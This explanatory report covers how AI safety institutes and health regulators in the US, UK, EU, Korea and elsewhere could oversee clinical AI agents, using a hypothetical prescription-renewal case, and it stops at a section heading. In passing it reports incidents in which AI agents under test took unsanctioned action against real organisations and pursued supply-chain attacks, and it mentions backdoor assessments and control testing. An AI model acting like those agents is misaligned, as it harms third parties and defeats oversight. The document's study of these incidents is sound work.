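# National AI safety institutes and the oversight of AI agents in healthcare

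## What is an AI safety institute, and what is a clinical AI agent?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023, and an international network of such bodies now has ten members. In the same years, hospitals began to use AI agents, which are built on the same general-purpose models that the institutes test. These agents can read a patient's record, draft an order and write to the patient. Governments did not create the institutes to oversee hospitals. Health regulators have powers there, but their expertise is in drugs, devices and care providers, and general-purpose models are new to them. Who could usefully examine an agent already in use in a clinic depends partly on law and money, and partly on which part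 of the agent has the problem.

### Why governments founded the institutes

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team working on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the change on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), addressed to a House of Lords committee by the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. The institute was launched a week later at Bletchley Park, during the first AI Safety Summit of governments and AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out its mission in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which was to keep the country and the world from being surprised by sudden advances in AI. In her foreword to the paper, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT, less than a year earlier, "a Sputnik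 moment for humanity".

The paper argued for a state body because most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon, also require secret information about weapons that a government does not share with software companies. The department therefore gave the institute three jobs: to evaluate models, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The institute would not be a regulator, would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not designate any system as "safe".

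The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the American institute while the commerce secretary was at the British summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency that does not regulate. It asked the institute to develop testing standards and ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and to provide test environments for researchers.

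Three years on, both bodies work mostly on models and misuse. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests leading models before and after release, including how much they help with cyber attacks, how well their safeguards hold and whether people can keep control of them. Its published work from the autumn of 2026 includes simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission, a study of whether filtering the training data of biological models makes them safer, and a free tool for following what an agent did during a long test. The American institute's remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations that concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessments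 of foreign models. It also writes methods, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

Neither agenda names healthcare. The closest thing in the founding documents is a British plan to evaluate "societal impacts", including privacy harms and biased outputs. The department expected to do some of that work after deployment, with usage data and incident reports. The British institute later changed "safety" in its name to "security", but it still lists human influence and the resilience of critical sectors among its research areas. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, therefore goes too far in arguing that the change took civil society's concerns out of the institute's scope. But the institute's recent output covers cyber attacks,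 biology and the conduct of agents under test far more than those areas.

### Names and members

Name changes can make older documents about these institutes confusing. The UK body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In its documents, "SI" means AI in the ordinary sense, not a hypothetical machine that outthinks all humans. Some federal agencies were still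 writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

CAISI's place in government may also be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that three senior CAISI officials would work under two White House officials.

CAISI founded the international network in November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when members meeting in San Diego adopted the current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,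 Evaluation, and Science, and the UK became coordinator. Australia, Canada and Singapore still have an "AI Safety Institute", while the French body is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Canada's institute is also called CAISI, as OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) shows, so "CAISI" in a document could mean the US or the Canadian body.

### What makes a clinical agent different

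A clinical AI agent is an AI system in a care setting that plans and takes several steps using software tools. Two more familiar kinds of medical AI each produce one output from one input. An image classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns, for example, a probability of pneumonia. A documentation tool turns a conversation or a set of notes into a summary for a clinician to correct and sign. Errors by either can hurt people, but a tester can compare each output with a correct answer.

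An agent uses the result of one step to decide the next, and some of its steps change things outside the software. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Rasit Dinc and Nurittin Ardic sort the differences under four headings. Planning breaks a goal into steps, and action carries them out through tools, such as a query to the health record. Reflection checks the results and alerts a human when data are missing. Memory carries the patient's context from one visit to the next. Their example is an agent asked to "optimize anticoagulation for this patient", meaning to get the dose of a blood thinner right. It would look up the guidelines, estimate bleeding risk, check for interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule. This work used to take several separate systems or a person going from one to another.

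For Dinc and Ardic, an agent also has limited autonomy and needs a clinician's explicit consent for high-impact decisions. That requirement is sensible advice to hospitals but awkward as part of a definition, because it excludes systems that a hospital allows to act without approval, which are the ones that most need examining. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by an international group of researchers and companies, defines an agent more broadly, as a system that carries out multi-step tasks with relatively little human intervention. Under this definition, reviewers can check whether each agent needs approval and report any that do not.

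### A prescription renewal in four layers

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure is running out of tablets. She asks for a refill through her hospital's patient portal, where an agent handles such requests.

The agent opens her record and reads her medication list, allergies and latest blood results. It sends the list to a drug-interaction checker, a separate program, which returns a warning. A cardiologist added spironolactone three weeks ago, and the two drugs together can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level. The agent searches for a potassium result since that date and finds none. It drafts a renewal for 30 days instead of the usual 90, adds a request for a blood test, and puts both in a physician's queue with a note explaining why. After the physician approves, the agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy and messages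 the patient that the tablets are on their way and that she needs a blood test this week.

To the patient this is one service. Behind it are four layers, usually in different hands.

| Layer | What it is in the example | Who controls it | What evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The general-purpose model that generates each step | The AI developer | Test results, safety reports, version history |
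| Vendor's product | The instructions, tool connections and built-in checks that make the model a renewal agent | The vendor | Design documents, the vendor's own tests, software changes, technical error logs |
| Hospital's configuration | Which records the agent may open, which drugs it may renew, who must approve | The hospital's clinical and IT managers | Settings, access permissions, approval policy, results of local trials |
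| Use | The physician's review, the patient's request and her reply | Staff and patients | The agent log, entries in the health record, corrections, complaints |

The agent log records what the agent read, which tools it called, what it produced and who approved it. The hospital or the vendor may hold the log, or each may hold part of it.

The layers can overlap. A developer may sell directly to hospitals, and a large hospital may build its own product on a base model that it rents. The layers also change at different times. For example, a developer can release a new version of the model while the hospital's settings stay the same.

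Suppose the renewal goes wrong. The patient receives 90 days of tablets and no blood test, and a month later she is in the emergency department with an abnormal heart rhythm. Perhaps the base model received the interaction warning but left it out of the draft. Perhaps the checker timed out, and the vendor's software passed on the empty reply as "no interactions found". The hospital may have given the agent access to its own medication list but not to the cardiology clinic's, so the agent had no record of the second drug. Or the draft may have included the warning, and the physician, with sixty more in the queue, clicked "approve". Testing the base model on its own could catch only the first of these faults.

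Dinc and Ardic believe that the faults of medical agents often lie in the workflow, such as misusing a tool or failing to report uncertainty, more than in a single wrong prediction. Their paper is a viewpoint and does not count failures, so this is informed opinion. The institutes have begun to work on the same problem. Singapore's has written about how to test whole AI systems rather than models, in one of several papers by network members that the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility for faults by each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications. For the renewal agent, that would mean working through the table row by row.

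### Evaluation, audit, inspection, certification, investigation

People often use "audit" for any outside look at an AI system. Five different activities go under that word, and they need different things.

An evaluation tests what a model or agent does on set tasks. A tester could give the renewal agent 500 made-up patients and count the dangerous interactions it misses. The tester would need access to the agent and a set of cases with known answers, but no legal power if the vendor is willing.

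An audit examines a system, its records and its operator against stated criteria and ends in a finding. If the criterion is that a physician approves every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, the auditor samples the agent's log and looks for renewals sent without prior approval. An audit therefore needs criteria and access to the operator's records, which the operator may grant voluntarily.

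Only inspection depends on a legal right to demand documents, data or entry without the consent of the body being inspected. Whether an institute has that right over a hospital depends on statute. The British institute was not a regulator when it was founded.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It requires a standard, evidence of compliance and a certifier that buyers or the law will accept. Certification becomes out of date when the product changes, which is a problem for software whose base model may be replaced several times a year. The UK refuses to designate any system "safe", so its institute does not certify systems.

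An incident investigation starts from a harm or a near miss and works backwards to the cause. The investigator first has to learn of the event through incident reporting, which NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes as a formal notification to a designated authority. The investigator then needs intact logs and access to every party that might have caused the harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done one such investigation, into a routine cyber test of its own in 2026, during which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and in October published an analysis of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. In the case of the woman with the potassium problem, however, an investigator would have to collect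 evidence from a developer, a vendor and a hospital, any of which might prefer not to share it.

Powers to compel that evidence belong mainly to the health regulators. These are the chief ones:

- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some clinical software counts as a device.
- The Office for Civil Rights, in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health information.
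- The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices.
- The Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and other providers of care in England.
- In the European Union, national authorities police the market in medical devices, and independent "notified bodies" assess the riskier ones before sale.
- Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency reviews devices for the health ministry.

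## What legal authority do the institutes have over healthcare?

The American and British institutes work by agreement, mostly with the companies that make base models, and cannot order a hospital or vendor to hand over an agent log. The European Union and South Korea have given their AI bodies stronger legal backing, but the powers apply mainly to developers and vendors.

### CAISSI's mandate

The American institute's mandate comes from the Commerce Department, not from an act of Congress. NIST publishes the mandate as a list of six tasks, and none of them gives the institute the power to demand anything.

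CAISI's first task is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. This task covers every sector, so CAISI could publish a guideline on testing agents that read health records, but hospitals would not have to follow it.

CAISI also makes its voluntary agreements with private "developers and evaluators", and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. A prescription-renewal agent that misses a potassium warning could kill a patient, but few people would call that a national security risk. An agent that attackers could hijack to copy a whole hospital chain's records is much closer to one, because cybersecurity is one of the three risks in CAISI's mandate. CAISI therefore has a stronger case for testing a clinical agent's security than for testing its medical decisions.

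CAISSI assesses how widely people adopt foreign AI systems and whether those from adversary countries contain backdoors or other vulnerabilities. If a vendor builds its agent on a Chinese model with downloadable weights, CAISSI has a reason to examine that model and can run it without anyone's permission. It has already assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June 2026.

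CAISI also has the diplomatic task of representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This would not stop it from helping a health regulator at home, but the Commerce Department clearly did not design it as an inspection body.

The remaining task is to coordinate with other federal agencies on evaluations. The agencies listed are the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the intelligence agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services, which contains both the FDA and the office that enforces HIPAA, is not on the list.

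The word "including" comes before the list, so CAISSI may also work with agencies that the list omits, and it already does. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March show the National Institutes of Health, the health department's research arm, as a member of a taskforce on AI and national security that CAISSI chairs. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended that NIST start efforts in particular fields, such as healthcare, to develop national standards and measure gains in productivity. CAISSI could lend testers to the FDA, or evaluate a base model that many clinical vendors use, without any change to its mandate.

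CAISSI does not have to consult the health department, which does not have to respond to CAISSI. The National Institutes of Health do not regulate medical devices or privacy. Even if the Commerce Department added the whole health department to the list of agencies CAISSI coordinates with, CAISSI would gain no authority over hospitals, because a duty to coordinate with a regulator does not confer any of the regulator's powers.

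NIST's AI work rests largely on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, under which it does measurement research and maintains a voluntary framework for managing risk. Congress has not given it powers of compulsion over AI like those it has for building failures. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, NIST's teams can enter the site of a serious building failure, and its director can issue subpoenas.

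### What CAISSI's agreements allow

CAISSI has no legal powers, so it can see only what its partners agree to show it. One of the two groups of agreements that NIST described in March consists of memoranda of understanding, including some with leading developers. These give CAISSI privileged access to models before and after deployment. CAISSI and the developer share results in confidence, and the developer waives the terms of service that would otherwise forbid testers from breaking the model's safeguards.

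Research and data agreements cover private benchmarks and company data on how AI is spreading. The partners NIST names individually include the research organisations METR and RAND, the data company Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, but no hospital or clinical vendor. More than 290 organisations also take part through a consortium. A hospital could sign a research and data agreement and supply test cases, or even agent logs, within the limits of privacy law, but it could also refuse.

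Confidentiality is a drawback for organizations that use the tested models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing, and some frontier companies had no agreement. If CAISI found that a model tended to drop warnings from other software, the developer would learn of it, but a hospital running a renewal agent on that model might not.

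### The new name and the White House

By 12 October 2026, within two weeks of Trump's order on terminology, Reuters was calling the institute CAISSI. The new name did not change its powers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI and exempted old rules, contracts and grants from the new wording.

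Who directs the staff could matter more. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This would make the science office, a partner agency in the mandate, more like a supervisor. According to the October Reuters story, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

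In the latest account, an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The director of NIST was still standing in as the institute's head. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the institute might gain prominence and perhaps money.

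Neither outcome would give CAISSI more authority over a clinic. The more immediate concern for hospitals is that CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. NIST still issues draft guidance on testing, but a hospital choosing between two vendors needs to know about the models their products use.

### Testing models before release

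CAISSI also has a role in the federal scheme for testing frontier models before release. Trump created the scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order does not name CAISSI.

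Under the scheme, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The scheme is voluntary, and a separate clause prevents agencies from reading it as authority for compulsory licences or clearance.

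The US administration settled the details of its voluntary AI safety tests at the start of August, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). It had still not published its framework for testing AI models in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Reuters reported in October that CAISSI plays a role in the framework, but it is hard to say how large.

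The order directs federal officials to make cybersecurity tools, and where appropriate the covered models themselves, easier to get for operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals". The scheme does not test whether a model makes clinical mistakes. Hospital groups also cannot easily tell whether they might become trusted partners, because the government has published no criteria. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls for NIST to write them. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it.

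The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also listed a case in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The federal government can evidently act on a base model, but not under CAISI's mandate. Such a suspension could also disable any clinical agent that depended on the model, even if no official had reviewed the agent's use in hospitals.

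### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no founding statute, and its staff have no legal right to demand a model, a document or entry to a building. They can test a model if its developer gives them access or if its weights are public.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, described the institute's new focus on security in a written statement to Parliament on 24 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Kyle listed defence, security and policing bodies as partners, but no health bodies.

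Kyle also told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias or discrimination, which his department handled through other programmes. A common worry about clinical AI, that it serves some groups of patients worse than others, is therefore at the edge of the institute's remit. A study comparing how the renewal agent treats patients of different ethnic backgrounds would fit better into the department's work on fairness and AI assurance.

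Other parts of the statement are more relevant to healthcare. Kyle noted that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse, and that Britain was deploying AI across its economy and critical infrastructure. An agent that sends prescriptions without the required approval would be a small example of danger from the model itself. These points give the institute a good reason to study clinical agents, but they do not give it a right to access them.

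A British government could still do a good deal without new legislation. The National Health Service (NHS) is part of the state, and ministers have far more influence over it than American officials have over private hospitals. They could arrange for the institute to join an NHS trial of an agent. Vendors would have to agree, unless their NHS contracts already required them to cooperate.

### More law in Brussels and Seoul

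The European Union has gone furthest in granting legal authority. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a model's developer. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model and demand access to its source code. The Commission can also use Article 92 to investigate "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include serious effects on public health that can spread at scale. Article 93 covers remedies, up to withdrawing a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's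 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European rules also help vendors. A developer must give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do, and those companies can complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules. If a vendor discovered that its renewal agent was losing drug warnings because of a fault the developer never documented, it could take this to the AI Office, which has power over the developer, while an American vendor would have to rely mainly on its contract.

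The AI Office has much less power over products built on a model than over the model itself. National authorities supervise most products built with AI, and medical devices have their own regime. As an exception, Article 75 lets the AI Office supervise both the model and the product when one company develops them, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed removing medical devices and other regulated products from that exception. A vendor that heavily retrains a model can also become a model provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original, which few clinical vendors would approach. The AI Office's powers over models do not cover a hospital that only uses an agent.

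Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides for an institute to research AI risks and develop ways of evaluating safety. The Ministry of Science and ICT holds the power to investigate. Under Article 40, it can require a business to submit material and can send officials to the business's premises when it suspects a breach of certain duties. The minister orders the investigation, and the institute can supply technical knowledge for it.

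The Korean law is also unusually explicit about medicine, listing healthcare and medical devices among its "high-impact" uses of AI. It imposes duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so it would cover a vendor selling a renewal agent but may not cover a hospital that only uses the agent. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can also order a business to stop or correct a breach, which would worry a large vendor more than the fine.

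Most other governments founded their institutes by administrative decision.

| Institute | Legal basis | Power to compel | Health remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISSI) | Commerce Department mandate | None | None named |
| United Kingdom (UK AISI) | Part of a ministry, no statute | None | None named |
| European Union (AI Office) | AI Act | Yes, over developers of general-purpose models | Public health counts in judging systemic risk |
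| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Held by the ministry | Healthcare is a "high-impact" use under the Act |
| Japan | Government decision, 2024; housed in a public IT agency | None | A working group on healthcare |
| Singapore | Government designation of a university centre, 2024 | None | None specific |
| Canada | Programme of the industry department, 2024 | None | None specific |
| India | Part of the IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission, 2025 | None | None specific |
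| Australia | Part of the industry department, announced in 2025 | None | None specific; advises existing regulators |

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 allows the government to look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance to the companies involved. The law carries no penalties, and these functions belong to the government as a whole, not to the AI safety institute.

### Could an institute review the renewal agent today?

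If the patient on lisinopril ended up in the emergency department, an institute's power to find out why would depend on the jurisdiction. In some places it could compel an answer. In others it could request one through an existing agreement, or it would have to wait for an invitation.

The base model is the easiest layer to investigate. The AI Office could compel the developer to provide documents and access, as long as it was checking compliance with the Act or investigating a systemic risk. One patient's injury probably wouldn't show a systemic risk, but a fault that affected thousands of hospitals might. Korea's ministry could use its own powers if it suspected a breach. CAISI and UK AISI could request access from developers that have signed agreements with them. If the vendor used an open-weight model, any institute could download and test it, although the vendor may have altered its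 own copy.

None of the institutes has a general power to compel the vendor to provide access to its product. CAISSI's mandate refers to "developers", which is broad enough to include a company that builds agents on someone else's model. CAISSI could therefore offer the vendor an agreement, but the vendor would have no obligation to cooperate unless it signed. The British institute would be in the same position. In Europe, the AI Office might have some authority if the model's developer had also built the agent, depending on how the rules treat medical devices. Korea's ministry could investigate the vendor over a suspected breach and draw on the institute's expertise.

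The hospital's configuration is even harder to examine. An American or British tester could look at the settings only if the hospital agreed, and the AI Office's powers over models do not cover those settings. The vendor could perhaps describe the settings it had installed, but not any changes the hospital's IT managers had made since.

Access to the agent in use is even harder to get, because the hospital's consent may not be enough. The log would record whether the warning reached the physician and how long she spent on it before clicking "approve", but it would also contain the patient's diagnoses, drugs and messages. Before sharing it with CAISI, the hospital would have to find a lawful way to disclose it under HIPAA or remove the information that identifies the patient.

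An institute could also assist a health regulator's investigation. If the FDA or the MHRA opened one under its own powers, it could ask institute staff to help interpret the evidence or rerun the agent on test cases. The regulator would still need legal authority over that particular agent, and only the regulator could issue orders to the vendor or the hospital.

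## Which regulators already oversee clinical AI, and what do they leave uncovered?

Device regulators such as the FDA and the MHRA have strong powers over companies that sell clinical agents, but only when the software counts as a medical device. In the European Union, the prescription-renewal agent almost certainly counts as one. In Britain it probably does too, although its vendor might be able to sell it without an outside check. In the United States, the vendor could reasonably argue that the agent is not a device, as long as a physician approves every renewal.

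### When software is a medical device in the United States

The FDA's authority over a product depends on the product's intended use. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes a statement that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency can infer that intention from the product's labels, advertising and design. A language model sold for adjusting insulin doses is therefore a device, even though the same model sold as a writing assistant is not.

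Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the act excludes software for administrative support, healthy living, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of certain data. It also excludes some decision support for clinicians. These exclusions apply to individual functions, so a single product can contain both device and non-device functions.

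A device maker must register with the FDA, run a quality system and report serious harm, and the FDA can inspect its premises. How much the agency reviews before sale depends on the device's risk. Most AI devices are in the middle of three risk classes and take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A novel product of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route instead. The riskiest products need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

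The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About 97% of the devices authorised by late 2023 went through the 510(k) route. The evidence behind them is often limited. A review of 691 of them found that only 1.6% cited data from a randomised trial.

### The exemption for decision support

Decision support is the exclusion that matters most for agents. The law firm guide Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the four conditions in the statute. The maker must intend the software:

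- not to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic devices and sensors;
- to display, analyse or print medical information;
- to support a healthcare professional, or give one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely mainly on the software.

Software has to meet all four. A program that advises patients directly cannot qualify, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

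On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. The 2022 version had required software to offer a list of options, even when only one made clinical sense. The agency will now take no action against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other conditions. The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The renewal agent gives its physician one draft, so its vendor would benefit from the change. But the FDA has kept its old reading of the statute and chosen not to enforce it, so it could later decide to enforce it.

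Other parts of the guidance suit an agent less well. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines. A warning from an established drug-interaction checker would probably meet that standard, but the agent's decision to renew a prescription for 30 days instead of 90 might not, unless the vendor could cite a rule behind it. The FDA also wants software to give clinicians the details relevant to a decision without overloading them, which is hard when an agent has taken a dozen steps and any of them could be wrong.

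The FDA presented the revised guidance as being about AI, but the guidance does not discuss AI. Covington lists AI-generated prescription renewals among the products whose status remains unclear. A vendor can ask the agency about its product's status, or it can form its own view and start selling.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA normally reviews a fixed version of a device, and significant changes need a new submission. That suits a hip implant better than an agent, whose base model keeps changing. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

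Makers have been slow to use the plans. Only 30 of the 295 AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025 had one, according to IntuitionLabs.

These plans work best when the vendor controls the change. A vendor that retrains its own image classifier can specify the data and the pass mark beforehand, but one that rents a base model may not know what the developer will alter, or when. In 2024 Innolitics, a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review, asked the agency whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change. The FDA has since asked the whole industry about the wider problem. Until it decides, vendors can protect themselves with contracts that fix the model version and require advance notice of updates.

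### The FDA on generative AI and agents

A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that was generative.

The FDA has cleared at least one product that communicates with patients. On 25 June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it calls the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) tentatively links the announcement to a clearance dated 23 December 2025 for software that manages insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes.

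The product's conversational agent collects blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms from the patient, and a separate clinical service calculates the insulin instructions within limits a clinician has set. The company's change control plan requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The FDA cleared the software without clinical testing, as the equivalent of an older insulin calculator.

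The public record of the clearance does not name a language model, so the health department may class the product as a dose calculator with a conversational front end. That would explain the department's count of zero. The clearance is still a useful precedent for vendors, but a narrow one. If a renewal agent uses a language model to decide whether to shorten a prescription, the model is making a kind of decision that the FDA-cleared product leaves to fixed rules.

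The FDA sets out its thinking on less constrained systems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy. Several of its 26 questions are about agents (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

The paper proposes placing each software function on a grid. One axis measures autonomy in four levels: giving information, steering a person towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. For example, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank lower on this second axis than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The renewal agent acts under supervision as long as the physician approves each draft, and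 a missed potassium warning could cause severe harm.

The FDA would then test the device somewhat as medical boards test doctors, first on set cases and then in more realistic conditions. For agents, the set cases would check whether the system plans within safe limits, recognises errors in its tools and stops for a human before doing something irreversible. Such a test could catch the fault where the interaction checker times out and the vendor's software reports no interactions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also wants views on whether multi-step action, outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra oversight.

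The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics is enthusiastic. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. It also has a commercial interest, since its clients would pay for less testing before launch. Lenz is more doubtful. The FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices and, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through. She adds that the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority, a question the agency expressly did not address. Congress has separately told the FDA to report what changes to its powers it needs to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment.

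Someone would also have to do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience they do not always do so.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that in early November the agency still planned to develop a policy. Formal guidance could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance only years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the interim, it made policy through individual clearances, and it may do so again. A pilot called TEMPO already lets some companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation.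 One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

### Medicare and the states

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, sets conditions that hospitals must meet to take part. These conditions require drug orders to come from authorised practitioners but do not set tests for AI agents. Medicare's more specific rules on AI concern insurance. Private Medicare Advantage plans may use an algorithm to help decide what to cover but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

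States license clinicians and decide who may prescribe. Most would expect a licensed person to approve the lisinopril renewal, although Utah has allowed a pilot in which AI renews some prescriptions without a physician. Several states have also passed laws on AI in care:

- California requires providers to label messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI has written, and to explain how to reach a human. The rule does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.
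- Texas requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.
- Illinois bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions.

In California, the renewal agent's message to the patient therefore needs the label unless a licensed provider reviews it. The physician approves the prescription and the blood test, but the agent may write the message after that approval. The label would not help anyone find out whether the agent had missed a drug interaction.

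### Britain's plan for staged approval

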